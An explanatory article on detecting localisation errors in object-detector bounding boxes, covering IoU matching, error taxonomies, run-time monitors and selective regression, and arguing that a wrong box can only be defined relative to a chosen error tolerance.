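# Detecting errors in regression outputs: object localisation and the need for an error bound

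## What is a localisation error, and what does detecting one at run time involve?

Object detection is a computer vision task in which a program must find every object of certain kinds, such as cars and pedestrians, in an image and report where each one is. Almost all current detectors are neural networks trained on images in which people had marked the objects by hand.

Each report combines classification and regression. The network classifies the object by picking one label from a fixed list, and that label is either right or wrong. It locates the object by regression, which means predicting numbers on a continuous scale. Here, four numbers define a bounding box, the upright rectangle around an object. One common choice is the horizontal and vertical position of the box's centre plus its width and height. A localisation error is a difference between the predicted rectangle and the one that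 correctly encloses the object.

Engineers working on self-driving vehicles often reserve "localisation" for finding the vehicle's own position. According to Yatbaz, Dianati and Woodman, in *Introspection of DNN-based Perception Functions in Automated Driving Systems*, a vehicle's perception system must determine that position as well as the identity and location of the objects around it. Below, "localisation" always means locating an object.

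### From image to boxes

*What's in the Black Box?* (Miller, Moghadam and colleagues, 2022) traces the steps inside a common family of detectors. These detectors start from a large set of candidate boxes. For an image of 640 by 480 pixels, the detector Faster R-CNN produces 1,000 candidates and RetinaNet produces 163,206. The network's box regressor shifts and stretches each candidate to fit any object inside it, and its classifier gives each candidate a score for every class and for "background". Candidates with a high enough class score become detections, each consisting of a box, a class label and the score, called its confidence.

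That confidence applies to the label. A score of 0.95 next to "car" expresses how strongly the classifier favours "car" over the alternatives, but the left edge of the box may still be 30 pixels off. Some newer systems lack a confidence score altogether. *Evaluating Large Vision-language Models for Surgical Tool Detection*, a 2026 study of models that process both text and images, obtained boxes and labels but no confidence scores.

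Detectors usually produce several detections of the same object, so most finish with a clean-up step called non-maximum suppression. This step only deletes boxes, although people often describe it as merging them. For each class, it sorts the detections by confidence, then goes through them in order and deletes any box that overlaps heavily with a more confident one. It therefore keeps the box with the highest class score, which may not be the box that fits the object best. Miller and colleagues found that on COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs, about 7% of the objects that Faster R-CNN failed to detect had a well-placed box with the right label until this step removed it. On a collection of low-light images, the figure was nearly 14%.

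*Learned Non-Maximum Suppression for 3D Object Detection* (2026) reports that non-maximum suppression is still widely used. A milder variant lowers the scores of overlapping boxes instead of deleting them. Other detectors learn to output one box per object and skip the step; *Ultralytics YOLO26* (2026) traces this change in the YOLO family to YOLOv10. Such designs remove one cause of bad boxes but do not change the regression itself.

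### Comparing a box with the truth

In testing, someone has annotated each image, and the annotated box serves as the ground truth. The usual measure of agreement is intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. It runs from 0 for boxes that do not overlap to 1 for identical ones. Suppose the true box around a pedestrian is 100 pixels wide and 200 high, and the predicted box is the same size but 10 pixels too far to the right. The two share 90 × 200 = 18,000 pixels and together cover 20,000 + 20,000 − 18,000 = 22,000, so the IoU is 18,000 / 22,000, or about 0.82.

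The tester then sets a minimum IoU, most often 0.5. A detection with the right class that reaches the minimum is a true positive. A detection that matches no object is a false positive, and an object that no detection matches is a false negative.

Published rules differ on which detection to match to an object when two qualify. *TIDE* (Bolya, Foley and colleagues, 2020), a toolbox for analysing detector errors, matches the object to the detection with the highest overlap, whereas Miller and colleagues match it to whichever detection comes first. Suppose a car has one box with confidence 0.9 and IoU 0.6, and another with confidence 0.8 and IoU 0.85. Under the highest-overlap rule, the second box is correct and the first is a false positive. Under the first-match rule, if detections are processed from most to least confident, the first box is correct and the second is a false positive. The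 choice of rule can change a monitor's measured success because it determines which boxes count as errors.

The ground truth can also be wrong. Bolya and colleagues inspected the 100 most confident localisation errors of the detector Mask R-CNN on COCO and traced 30 of them to bad annotations, such as a box drawn too large.

### Localisation errors among the other errors

A false positive can arise in several ways, only some of which concern the box. Bolya and colleagues sort a detector's errors into six types. They use an IoU of 0.5 as the threshold for a well-placed box and treat a box with an IoU of 0.1 or less as lying on background.

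| Error type | What the detector output | Best IoU with a real object |
|---|---|---|
| Localisation | Right class, badly placed box | 0.1 to 0.5 |
| Classification | Wrong class, well-placed box | 0.5 or more |
| Both | Wrong class, badly placed box | 0.1 to 0.5 |
| Duplicate | A further good box on an object that already has its match | 0.5 or more |
| Background | A box where no annotated object lies | 0.1 or less |
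| Missed object | No box that the localisation or classification rows would cover | Not applicable |

*Are All Marine Species Created Equal?* (2025) points out that a localisation error counts against a detector twice. The misplaced box is a false positive, and the object it should have enclosed goes unmatched, so it counts as a false negative.

How much each type of error matters depends on the images and the IoU cut-off. Bolya and colleagues measure this by correcting every error of one type and recording the gain in average precision, a score out of 100 that rises when a detector finds objects and falls when it makes false detections. For Mask R-CNN on COCO, correcting localisation errors gained 6.2 points and correcting missed objects gained 7.0. When they raised the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.7, the gain from correcting localisation errors rose to 18.1 points, although the predicted boxes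 were the same. Missed objects matter most in drone photographs, where most objects are tiny. *LAF-YOLOv10 with Partial Convolution Backbone, Attention-Guided Feature Pyramid, Auxiliary P2 Head* (2026) reports that missed objects lowered its detector's score by 10.2 points and background detections lowered it by 6.4.

The name of an error type describes the output, not the part of the network at fault. When Miller and colleagues tested detectors on COCO, around 40% of the undetected objects had a badly placed box nearby, with or without the right label. Yet the box regressor caused at most 2.5% of all missed detections. In most of the "localisation" cases, the detector had internally produced a well-placed box, but the classifier had scored it too low. The 2.5% figure somewhat understates the regressor's failures, because the test counted one only if the regressor had spoiled every well-placed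 candidate, and it used only an IoU threshold of 0.5. Even so, the figure is a reason to doubt that a monitor can find all bad boxes by watching the regressor alone.

### Scoring predictions without the truth

Once the detector is in operation, there are no annotated boxes to check its predictions against. A run-time monitor is a component that must decide, without this ground truth, whether to trust a prediction. Mohseni, Yu and colleagues (2021) note in *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* that monitors for ordinary software follow rules that catch hardware faults and crashes. Such rules would miss a box drawn around only half a lorry, because the network has not crashed and its output is a valid rectangle.

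The monitor therefore computes a score for each prediction, with higher values meaning more suspect, and raises an alarm when the score exceeds an alarm threshold δ. According to Yatbaz and colleagues, it can use the sensor data, values from inside the network, the network's output or a mixture of these. After an alarm, a partly automated car might hand control back to the driver, and a more fully automated one might perform a manoeuvre that minimises risk. The threshold δ applies to the monitor's score and has no fixed relation to pixels or IoU, so it is different from the tolerance, which is the largest error that still counts as correct.

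Scoring each box that a detector outputs cannot reveal objects the detector missed, because those objects have no box to score. This limitation applies to the method of Nakaya, Higuchi and Ishida (2026), who in *From internal representations to model improvement through prediction errors* estimate six outcome probabilities for every output box without using annotations for the image. Detecting missed objects requires a monitor that analyses the image or regions of it.

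Engineers assess a monitor offline, on images for which they have the ground truth. A false alarm is the rejection of an acceptable box, and a missed error is the acceptance of a bad one. Lowering the threshold δ reduces missed errors at the expense of more false alarms. To compare monitors without choosing one threshold, researchers vary δ over its whole range and plot the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which shows the share of bad boxes that trigger the alarm against the share of acceptable boxes that do. The area under the curve is the probability that a randomly chosen bad box has a higher score than a randomly chosen acceptable box, with ties counting as half. A useless score gives an area of 0.5, and a perfect score gives 1.

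The area under the ROC curve does not depend on how rare bad boxes are, so it can be misleading. If 50 of 1,000 boxes are bad, a monitor that at some threshold catches 90% of the bad ones and rejects 10% of the rest raises 45 justified alarms and 95 false ones. Its ROC curve would look respectable even though about two thirds of its alarms would be false.

Many monitors take their score from an estimate of the detector's uncertainty, which has two sources. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the data. If a parked van hides a pedestrian's legs, the image does not show where the lower edge of the box belongs, and more training pictures would not change that. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an overturned truck. A detector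 trained only on upright trucks may be uncertain about it even when it is in plain sight, and suitable training pictures could fix that. Ensembles and Bayesian neural networks, which a later section explains, try to estimate both kinds.

### Unusual images and wrong boxes

Much of the research on monitoring addresses a related problem, out-of-distribution detection, which means flagging inputs that differ from the training data. *A Holistic Assessment of the Reliability of Machine Learning Systems* (2023) describes this as computing a score and comparing it with a preset threshold. Detecting localisation errors appears to work the same way, but the aim is to flag wrong boxes, which can occur on ordinary images and need not occur on unusual ones.

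In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) tested how much out-of-distribution detection differs from error detection. They simulated a perfect out-of-distribution detector, which rejects every image from outside the training distribution and accepts all others, and counted how many errors it would stop for two networks and 27 sets of unusual images. The easiest sets contained classes that the network had never learned, so every answer on them was wrong. Even with these sets, in the median case, the detector missed more than 7% of all errors because they occurred on ordinary images. With blurred, brightened or deliberately manipulated images, it missed more errors and also rejected many correct answers. The exact shares depend on how many unusual images a test contains. The networks were image classifiers, so the result applies to bounding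 boxes only by analogy.

In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, an overlapping group of researchers (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) tested monitors directly on boxes. They trained a small YOLO detector to find the runway in simulated views from a landing aircraft. They required an IoU of 0.7 and counted an image as an error if it contained any false positive or false negative, so the error count combines misplaced boxes with missed runways. The detector erred on 20.2% of 2,212 test images. One monitor compared each image's brightness, saturation and similar properties with those of the training images. It rejected 19.1% of the images and caught 20% of the errors, which is hardly better than rejecting the same number at random. Another monitor, which used the detector's internal values, also caught 20% of the errors but rejected only 10.6%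 of the images.

These two monitors and a third, which checked that the aircraft was within its permitted approach path, together caught 48% of the errors. They also rejected images that the detector had handled correctly, which made up 31% of all images. Dario and colleagues judge such losses of availability too high for safety-critical use. They deliberately chose simple monitors, so the figures do not show how well the best monitors of either kind could perform.

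The difference was clearer on artificially degraded images. In the heaviest of three levels of fog, the detector still found the runway to the required accuracy in 71% of images, but the monitor of image properties rejected 94% of those good results. Under the heaviest noise, the detector failed on 82% of images. The monitor of image properties caught all of these failures by rejecting every image, while the monitor of internal values caught about 6% of them. Out-of-distribution detection is therefore a sensible guard against badly degraded input but a poor substitute for checking each individual box.

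To specify what an error monitor should catch, Guérin and colleagues define a model's scope as the set of inputs on which its prediction equals the ground truth. This definition works for class labels, but a bounding box has four continuous coordinates, which almost never match the annotator's exactly. Taken literally, the definition would put nearly every image containing an object outside the scope of every detector. The runway study avoided this problem only by setting an IoU of 0.7 as good enough beforehand.

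## Why does a wrong box need a tolerance when a wrong label does not?

Someone testing an image classifier does not need a cut-off like the IoU of 0.7 in the runway study. If the annotator chose "car" and the classifier outputs "van", the output is wrong, and the tester does not have to decide how different a van is from a car.

For a classifier, "probability of error" has a definite meaning, which is the chance that the chosen label differs from the true one. Most classifiers also produce a rough estimate of it. Their last layer, called a softmax layer, outputs a number between 0 and 1 for each class, and these numbers add up to 1. If the top class gets 0.9 and the classifier is well calibrated, about nine in ten such answers are right, so the probability of error is 10%. Many classifiers are not well calibrated. Weiss and Tonella (2021), in *Fail-Safe Execution of Deep Learning based Systems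 through Uncertainty Monitoring*, warn that softmax values can severely overestimate a network's confidence. But an engineer can measure the overestimate by counting right and wrong answers on annotated images, without first having to decide what counts as wrong.

Shah, Bu and colleagues (2021) note in *Selective Regression Under Fairness Criteria* that there is no direct way to extract an uncertainty from a regressor built only to predict the average value of its target. Engineers can add an uncertainty estimate using the methods described in the section on ensembles and Bayesian networks. But even someone who knew the exact distribution of an object's true edge could not give the probability of error without first saying what counts as an error.

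### Exact agreement almost never happens

Suppose a detector places the left edge of a box at 212.4 pixels, and the true edge could lie anywhere nearby, with the probability spread smoothly. The probability that the true edge lies within an interval is the area under the probability curve over that interval. A single point has no width, so the probability that the edge lies at exactly 212.4 is zero, and the probability of some error is 1. This is true for both excellent and poor detectors, so checking whether a box differs from the truth can't distinguish good boxes from bad ones.

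Exact matches are rare, even though annotating in whole pixels makes them possible. If an edge's error is normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 4 pixels, the edge lands within half a pixel of the annotated position about 10% of the time. All four edges do so in about one in 10,000 boxes, if their errors are independent. Rounding to the nearest pixel is also already a tolerance of half a pixel, which comes from the file format rather than from a judgement about what the system needs. Detectors that predict coordinates as bins or tokens have a similar built-in tolerance of half a bin's width.

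*Beyond the Norms* (Altieri, Romanelli and colleagues, 2024) replaces equality with a tolerance. The user picks a discrepancy function, which is any non-negative measure of the difference between the prediction and the truth, and a limit ε > 0. A prediction is "ε-good" if its discrepancy is at most ε. For one edge of a box, the discrepancy can be the distance in pixels, so a localisation failure is an error above ε. For a whole box, it can be 1 − IoU, so a failure is an IoU below τ = 1 − ε. The paper leaves both choices to the application, and the next section discusses how to make them.

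With a tolerance ε, the probability of error is an ordinary probability again, P(E > ε | x), the chance that the error E exceeds ε given the input x. An engineer can check its calibration as they would for a classifier. Among edges with a predicted risk of 20%, about a fifth should be more than ε pixels off.

Reporting a regression model's "accuracy" as a percentage also requires a tolerance. *Uncertainty Aware Functional Behavior Prediction and Material Fatigue Assessment for Circular Factory* (2026) reports the share of predictions within 2% of the true value and plots how this share changes as the limit varies.

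### One edge with a Gaussian error

Suppose an edge's error follows a normal (Gaussian) distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The probability that it exceeds the tolerance in either direction is

P(|E| > ε) = 2[1 − Φ(ε/σ)],

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. *Intervention anchors and scientific verification in synthetic vascular predictive representations* (2026) uses this formula for the share of sound measurements that a test wrongly rejects because of noise. Applied to box edges, it gives the following values.

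| Tolerance ε | σ = 2 pixels | σ = 4 pixels | σ = 8 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 pixels | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 pixels | 1.2% | 21% | 53% |
| 10 pixels | below 0.001% | 1.2% | 21% |

In the middle column, the detector, image and uncertainty stay the same, but the probability of error is 100%, 21% or 1.2% depending on the tolerance ε. Any of these figures would therefore be meaningless without ε.

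The figures also depend on the discrepancy function. If a box fails when any of its four edges is off by more than ε, and the four errors are independent with σ = 4, the probability of failure is 61% when ε is 5 pixels and 4.9% when it is 10. Assuming independence simplifies the calculation but is probably wrong, since a box placed too far to the right has errors in both its left and right edges for the same reason.

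Altieri and colleagues add that no monitor can work if P(E > ε | x) is the same for every input, because no prediction is then riskier than another. For example, if every edge had an unbiased error with σ = 4, each would have the same 21% risk of exceeding a tolerance of 5 pixels. A badly chosen tolerance can cause the same problem even when σ varies, since every prediction fails at ε = 0 and none fails when ε is wider than the image.

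### The same monitor under different tolerances

The tolerance also affects how well a monitor scores in testing. Suppose a detector outputs ten boxes with the right class and IoUs of 0.95, 0.92, 0.90, 0.86, 0.82, 0.78, 0.72, 0.66, 0.55 and 0.40. A monitor without access to these values flags the last three. Its precision is the share of flagged boxes that are bad, and its recall is the share of bad boxes it flags.

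| Minimum IoU τ | Bad boxes | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 33% | 100% |
| 0.6 | 2 | 67% | 100% |
| 0.7 | 3 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.8 | 5 | 100% | 60% |
| 0.9 | 7 | 100% | 43% |

Two of the monitor's three alarms are false at τ = 0.5, but all three count as correct at τ = 0.7. Precision never falls as τ rises, because a stricter standard can turn acceptable boxes into bad ones but never the reverse. A developer can therefore get high precision by requiring a very high IoU.

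Comparing the monitor with random flagging removes part of this effect. Flagging three boxes at random gives an average precision equal to the share of bad boxes, which is 10% at τ = 0.5 and 30% at τ = 0.7. The monitor is 3.3 times as precise as random flagging at both thresholds, so the rise in its precision from 33% to 100% reflects the larger number of bad boxes rather than better detection. At τ = 0.9, the monitor is only 1.4 times as precise as random flagging.

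That comparison still needs a tolerance, because changing τ can reverse the ranking of two monitors. Suppose one monitor flags boxes with IoUs of 0.95, 0.92 and 0.40, and another flags boxes with IoUs of 0.72, 0.66 and 0.55. At τ = 0.5, the first monitor catches the only bad box and the second catches none. At τ = 0.75, all three of the second monitor's alarms are correct, but only one of the first monitor's is. Scores in real experiments also change with τ. In *Cost-Sensitive Uncertainty-Based Failure Recognition for Object Detection*, Kassem Sbeyti, Karg and colleagues (2024) found that uncertainty about the box became more useful relative to uncertainty about the class as they raised τ.

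### Tolerance and alarm threshold

The tolerance applies to a box's actual error, whereas δ is the alarm threshold on the monitor's score. The two are easy to confuse because both affect how many boxes are treated as bad.

Altieri and colleagues use both in a single rule, which raises an alarm when

P(E > ε | x) > δ.

The tolerance ε sets how large an error must be to count as a failure, and δ is the risk of failure the operator will accept. An edge with σ = 4 pixels has a 21% risk of exceeding a 5-pixel tolerance, which triggers an alarm if δ is 10% but not if δ is 30%. With a 10-pixel tolerance, the risk falls to 1.2%, and neither value of δ triggers an alarm.

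Altieri and colleagues prove that, if these probabilities were known exactly, no other monitor with the same false-alarm rate would catch more failures. In practice, the probabilities have to be estimated. One way is to estimate the distribution of the true value and add up the probability lying more than ε from the prediction. Another is to estimate the distribution of the discrepancy, which is a single number even when the target has four coordinates. Since either estimate may be inaccurate, they also propose a score based on how much two errors drawn independently for the same input would differ. This score is not a probability, so its alarm threshold is on a different scale.

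Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues identify this question of scale as a practical obstacle in object detection. Classification uncertainty lies between 0 and 1, so an engineer can require, say, 75% confidence and have some idea what that means. The uncertainty of a box coordinate is usually a standard deviation in pixels, which has no upper limit and no obvious cut-off. The same error in pixels also matters more for a small object than for a large one. Shifting a box sideways by 4 pixels reduces its IoU to 0.67 if the object is 20 pixels wide, but only to 0.98 if it is 400 pixels wide.

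A tolerance ε can supply the missing scale. If the form of the distribution can also be trusted, an engineer can convert σ into a probability of failure, as in the Gaussian table, and then choose δ as a percentage. That percentage will be wrong if the assumed distribution is wrong.

Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues calibrate the uncertainty and divide it by the width or height of the box to allow for the object's size. They then use annotated images to find the threshold δ, rather than converting the uncertainty into a probability of failure. For a fixed τ, they sort the detections into correct and false ones and vary δ to trace the ROC curve. The user sets a budget b, such as keeping 95% of the correct detections, and the method picks the δ that removes the most false detections within that budget. The threshold depends on τ because the sorting does, so they write it as δ(b, τ).

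Suppose a monitor's scores rank the ten boxes perfectly from best to worst, and the engineer wants to reject every bad box and keep every acceptable one. At τ = 0.5, δ must fall between the scores of the ninth and tenth boxes. At τ = 0.7, with the same scores and budget, δ must fall between those of the seventh and eighth.

Weiss and Tonella set the monitor's threshold from false alarms alone. They argue that the bad inputs available in testing may not resemble those the system will meet in operation, so the engineer should fix an acceptable false-alarm rate on ordinary validation data and accept whatever detection rate follows. This avoids collecting examples of failure, but a regression monitor still needs a tolerance, because a false alarm means rejecting an acceptable prediction. Weiss and Tonella note that the usual measures of a monitor apply to regression only once someone has defined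 an "acceptable imprecision". As an alternative, they suggest observing the whole system and counting only the inputs that make it fail. For a car, failure might mean a collision or coming within a set distance of a pedestrian. The engineer then doesn't have to choose a number of pixels directly, but still has to decide which outcomes are acceptable.

### Likelihood and severity

Weiss and Tonella define uncertainty quantification differently for classification and regression. For classification, the aim is to compute a single number that strictly increases with the likelihood that the prediction deviates from the ground truth. For regression, the number should strictly increase with the severity of the deviation. In *Selective Nonparametric Regression via Testing*, Noskov, Fishkov and Panov (2023) draw much the same distinction, between the probability of a wrong prediction and the expected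 error.

The definition suits continuous outputs because it needs no tolerance. A monitor can rank boxes by the expected severity of their errors, and an engineer can inspect the worst first. If all errors are Gaussian with mean zero, ranking by severity is the same as ranking by σ, which gives the same order as ranking by probability of failure at any positive tolerance ε.

That agreement no longer holds when some predictions are biased, meaning wrong in a consistent direction. For example, a detector might place one predicted edge about 6 pixels too far left on every object of a certain kind, with little variation, while its errors on another edge average zero but vary widely.

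| | Edge A | Edge B |
|---|---|---|
| Average error (bias) | 6 pixels | 0 pixels |
| Standard deviation | 1 pixel | 6 pixels |
| Expected squared error | 37 | 36 |
| Probability of an error above 5 pixels | 84% | 40% |
| Probability of an error above 10 pixels | 0.003% | 9.6% |

The two edges are almost equally bad by expected squared error, which is the squared bias plus the variance. But which edge matters more depends on the tolerance. An engineer with a 5-pixel tolerance should worry much more about edge A, while one with a 10-pixel tolerance can ignore A and should worry about B.

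To evaluate a regression monitor without choosing a threshold, Weiss and Tonella recommend the correlation between its uncertainty and the observed error. They name the point-biserial correlation, which by its textbook definition relates a continuous quantity to one with only two values, and so would require first sorting errors into acceptable and unacceptable. An ordinary correlation between the two continuous quantities avoids this. It shows whether larger uncertainties tend to accompany larger errors, but not how many unacceptable boxes the monitor would let through. The paper's experiments all use image classifiers, so they do not test the regression half of the definition.

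### Can average loss replace the tolerance?

Selective regression, a branch of statistics in which a model may decline to predict, raises a more serious objection to the need for a tolerance, because many of its methods contain no ε. They evaluate a model by its acceptance rate and its average loss, usually squared error, over the cases it accepts.

*SelectiveNet* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2019) mentions box coordinates as one possible target for such a method. Its network has one output for the prediction and another for the decision to accept it. The user specifies an acceptance rate, and training minimises the average loss over accepted cases while penalising the network if it accepts too few. The user can then fine-tune the cut-off, which serves as the alarm threshold, on data without annotations. For an acceptance rate of 80%, this only requires finding the value that 80% of the scores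 exceed. A user can therefore build and run a monitor without a tolerance.

Doing so makes the result harder to interpret. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, Geifman and El-Yaniv cut the average loss from 6.79% when accepting every answer to 0.86% when accepting 80%. In classification this loss is the error rate, so fewer than one in 100 accepted answers was wrong. Their regression experiment predicted the strength of concrete. For boxes, the corresponding result would be an average in squared pixels, and quite different sets of boxes can have the same average. Ten edges that are each 4 pixels off have an average squared error of 16. If nine are 1 pixel off and one is 12 pixels off, the average is 15.3, which is slightly better. A tolerance of 10 pixels gives no failures in the first set and one in the second, while a tolerance of 3 pixels gives ten in the first and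 still one in the second.

Another drawback of fixing the acceptance rate in advance is that the rate stays the same however accurate the boxes are. A monitor that always accepts 80% of boxes will reject a fifth of them even if every box is within a pixel of the truth, and will still accept 80% if every box is 50 pixels off.

An average can also hide the fact that a monitor increases the error for some groups. Shah and colleagues predicted people's annual medical expenses and let the model decline its most uncertain cases. As it accepted fewer cases, the error fell for women, the majority in the data, but rose for men. They use an invented example to show one way this can happen, in which the uncertainty estimate mainly captures the pattern in the larger group. A failure rate based on a tolerance could hide the same problem unless someone computed it for each group, so this finding counts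 against relying on any overall figure.

Other methods penalise rejection instead of fixing the acceptance rate. Noskov and colleagues use a risk equal to the expected squared error if the model predicts and to a fixed penalty λ if it abstains.

1. For a given input x, let the target Y have mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x). If the model predicts a value a, its expected squared error is E[(a − Y)² | x] = (a − μ(x))² + σ²(x).
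2. The first term is zero when a = μ(x), and nothing the model does can change the second. The best prediction is therefore μ(x), and its expected loss is σ²(x).
3. Abstaining costs λ. The model should therefore predict if σ²(x) < λ and abstain if σ²(x) > λ. If the two are equal, either choice costs the same.

Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *Regression with Cost-based Rejection*, derive the same rule for a cost that may vary from one input to another. They consider a cost easier to specify than a rejection rate, which may be true for some applications. For a box edge, however, the squared error is in squared pixels, so λ must be too. Setting λ = 25 means abstaining whenever the standard deviation exceeds 5 pixels. Choosing λ therefore means deciding how many squared pixels of error are as bad as an unnecessary braking manoeuvre, which is hardly easier than choosing a tolerance.

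λ combines two choices, the tolerance and the alarm threshold, in one number. If errors are Gaussian and unbiased, an edge with σ = 5 has a 4.6% chance of being more than 10 pixels off and a 32% chance of being more than 5 pixels off. The rule with λ = 25 therefore makes the same decisions as a 10-pixel tolerance with a 4.6% alarm threshold, or a 5-pixel tolerance with a 32% threshold. Setting λ alone does not determine which pair is intended, so a user who wants to know how often accepted boxes fail must still supply the tolerance ε.

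The derivation also assumes that the model predicts the true mean. Edge A above has a variance of only 1, so the rule would accept it at λ = 25 even though its expected squared error is 37. An implementation must also estimate the variance, and Noskov and colleagues point out that this estimate can be far off for inputs unlike the training data. Because they consider it safer to reject a good prediction than to accept a bad one, their method accepts a prediction only if the estimated variance is below λ by a margin, which is wider where training data are scarce.

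Cheng and colleagues train a second function to accept or reject predictions, which avoids estimating the variance. Each training example pushes that function towards rejection in proportion to its squared error and towards acceptance in proportion to the cost. The two pushes balance when the error equals the square root of the cost, which is 5 pixels for a cost of 25. This break-even point resembles a tolerance, but an error of 50 pixels pushes much harder towards rejection than one of 6. When harm grows with the size of the error, this is an advantage over a sharp limit.

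### The choices hidden in classification

Classifiers also involve choices, such as the threshold for raising an alarm. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, a 2024 study of monitors for neural networks, notes that most methods for monitoring classifiers produce a continuous score, so someone must choose the value that triggers an alarm. That choice affects which answers the system uses, but not what counts as a wrong answer. Weiss and Tonella report its effect for a traffic-sign classifier that was right on 81% of ordinary test images. With a threshold set for 1% false alarms on validation data, the monitor accepted 89% of the images, and the classifier was right on 90% of those. With a threshold set for 10% false alarms, the monitor accepted 75%, and the classifier was right on 97% of those.

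The costs of different errors also have to be chosen. Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues give the example of a detector for edible mushrooms, for which accepting a poisonous one is far worse than overlooking an edible one. In a search for archaeological artefacts, overlooking a genuine piece may be worse than examining a replica. Cost-based rejection for classifiers accounts for costs with Chow's rule. As Cheng and colleagues restate it, the classifier rejects an input if the probability of the most likely class is at most 1 − c, where c is the cost of rejecting. A wrong answer costs 1, so c lies between 0 and 1. If c is 0.1, the classifier should answer only when that probability is above 90%. The squared error of a box has no such natural maximum, so λ has no fixed range.

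Weiss and Tonella face the same problem, that a regression loss has no maximum, when they combine a model's performance on accepted cases with its acceptance rate in a single score. They need a lower and an upper bound to put the performance on a scale from 0 to 1. These are 0 and 1 for accuracy, but the engineer has to estimate them from data for a regression loss.

Labels can be ambiguous too. Weiss and Tonella show a handwritten digit that could be a 1 or a 4, and only the writer could say which is right. If an annotator picks one, that choice determines whether the classifier's answer counts as right or wrong. More generally, whoever draws up the list of classes decides which differences matter. Calling a van a car is an error if the list contains both, but not if the only class is "vehicle". In that sense, a class list acts as a tolerance, and the annotations already include it because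 the annotators had to pick their labels from the list. An annotated box, by contrast, consists of four coordinates, which don't indicate how far a prediction may differ from them.

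## How should the tolerance be set?

The annotations do not supply a tolerance, so someone has to choose one. The easiest way is to copy it from a benchmark, a public set of annotated images with fixed rules for scoring detectors. But benchmarks use different values, and their organisers chose them to compare detectors, not to keep a particular vehicle from hitting people.

### Benchmark thresholds

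The minimum IoU of 0.5 became standard through PASCAL VOC, a yearly detection contest that began in 2005. Its organisers set the value low to allow for inaccuracies in the annotated boxes. *Comparing Apples and Oranges* (2017), a study of detecting people on farmland, describes 0.5 as the convention in pedestrian detection, and *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) still uses it. KITTI, a collection of driving scenes, requires 0.7 for cars. COCO averages a detector's score over ten thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95.

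*Labels Are Not Perfect* (2020) points out that a score based on one threshold treats all boxes above it alike. COCO's average over ten thresholds gives extra credit for tighter boxes, which helps to rank detectors but not to run a monitor, which must accept or reject each box. A car box with an IoU of 0.6 is correct under PASCAL VOC's rule, wrong under KITTI's, and correct at three of COCO's thresholds. The range to average over is also a choice, and *Comparing Apples and Oranges* uses thresholds from 0.3 to 0.7.

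Bolya and colleagues use IoU limits of 0.5 and 0.1 for another purpose, to sort errors so that developers can see what to fix. In *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection*, Feifel, Franke and colleagues (2025) sort false positives differently. They call a box that fails to match a scale error if its centre is close to the true centre, within 20% of the true width and height. Otherwise, it is a localisation error if its IoU is at least 0.25 and a "ghost detection" if its IoU is lower. An off-centre box with an IoU of 0.15 is therefore a localisation error under Bolya and colleagues' scheme but a ghost detection under Feifel and colleagues'. Feifel and colleagues set their limits by trial, and consider ghosts the most disruptive errors for an automated vehicle.

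### Object size

The earlier example of a 4-pixel shift showed that IoU is stricter for small objects. Prokhorov and Kalinin (2026), in *Quantifying Annotation Agreement in Object Detection with Optimal Transport*, give the formula for two boxes of the same width w and height h whose centres differ by Δx and Δy. As long as the boxes overlap, they share an area of

I = (w − |Δx|)(h − |Δy|),

and the IoU is I / (2wh − I). Shifting a box of 100 by 200 pixels sideways by 10 pixels gives 0.82, as calculated earlier. The same shift leaves a box of 20 by 40 pixels with a shared area of 400 and a union of 1,200, so its IoU is only 0.33.

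For a purely sideways shift, the formula simplifies to (w − |Δx|) / (w + |Δx|). Solving it for the shift shows how many pixels each threshold allows.

| Minimum IoU τ | Object 20 pixels wide | 100 pixels wide | 400 pixels wide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6.7 | 33 | 133 |
| 0.7 | 3.5 | 18 | 71 |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 2.6 | 10 |

At τ = 0.95, the detector must place a small object to within half a pixel, while at τ = 0.5 it may misplace a large one by up to 133 pixels. Horizontal and vertical errors compound. A box shifted by 10% of its width and 10% of its height has an IoU of 0.68, just below KITTI's threshold for cars.

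An IoU threshold adjusts for distance to some extent, because distant objects look smaller. At τ = 0.5, the permitted sideways shift is always a third of the object's width, which is 0.6 metres for a car 1.8 metres wide and 0.17 metres for a pedestrian half a metre wide. But path planning gives no obvious reason to allow an error 3.6 times as large for a car as for a person.

The effect also appears with lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. *Coordinate Frame Recovery, Per Class NMS and Null Return Modelling* (2026) reports that a roadside lidar detector found pedestrians but placed their centres too inaccurately for their small footprint. The boxes fell below the minimum IoU and counted as false positives. An error of 0.25 metres reduces the IoU to 0.47 for a footprint 0.7 metres across, but only to 0.89 along a car 4.5 metres long. The remedy was to move each pedestrian box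 to the average position of the laser points inside it. This would not work for vehicles, because their laser points lie only on the sides facing the sensor.

nuScenes, another driving dataset, avoids this dependence on size by matching boxes by the distance between their centres. According to *Labels Are Not Perfect*, it then reports errors in position, size and orientation separately. A limit in metres is easier to relate to a vehicle's needs, but it requires a detector that outputs positions in metres rather than rectangles in an image.

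### How closely annotators agree

However the tolerance is expressed, testers cannot reliably measure errors smaller than those in the annotations. Papadopoulos, Uijlings and colleagues (2017), in *Extreme clicking for efficient object annotation*, estimated these errors in PASCAL VOC, where experts had marked many objects twice, once with a box and once by tracing the outline. The researchers fitted a box to each outline and compared it with the box the experts had drawn. The average IoU was 0.88, about the same as when each of a box's four coordinates is moved by 4 pixels. About 7% of the pairs had an IoU of 0.7 or less, so at τ = 0.7 a detector that exactly reproduced one set of boxes would fail on those objects when judged against the other set.

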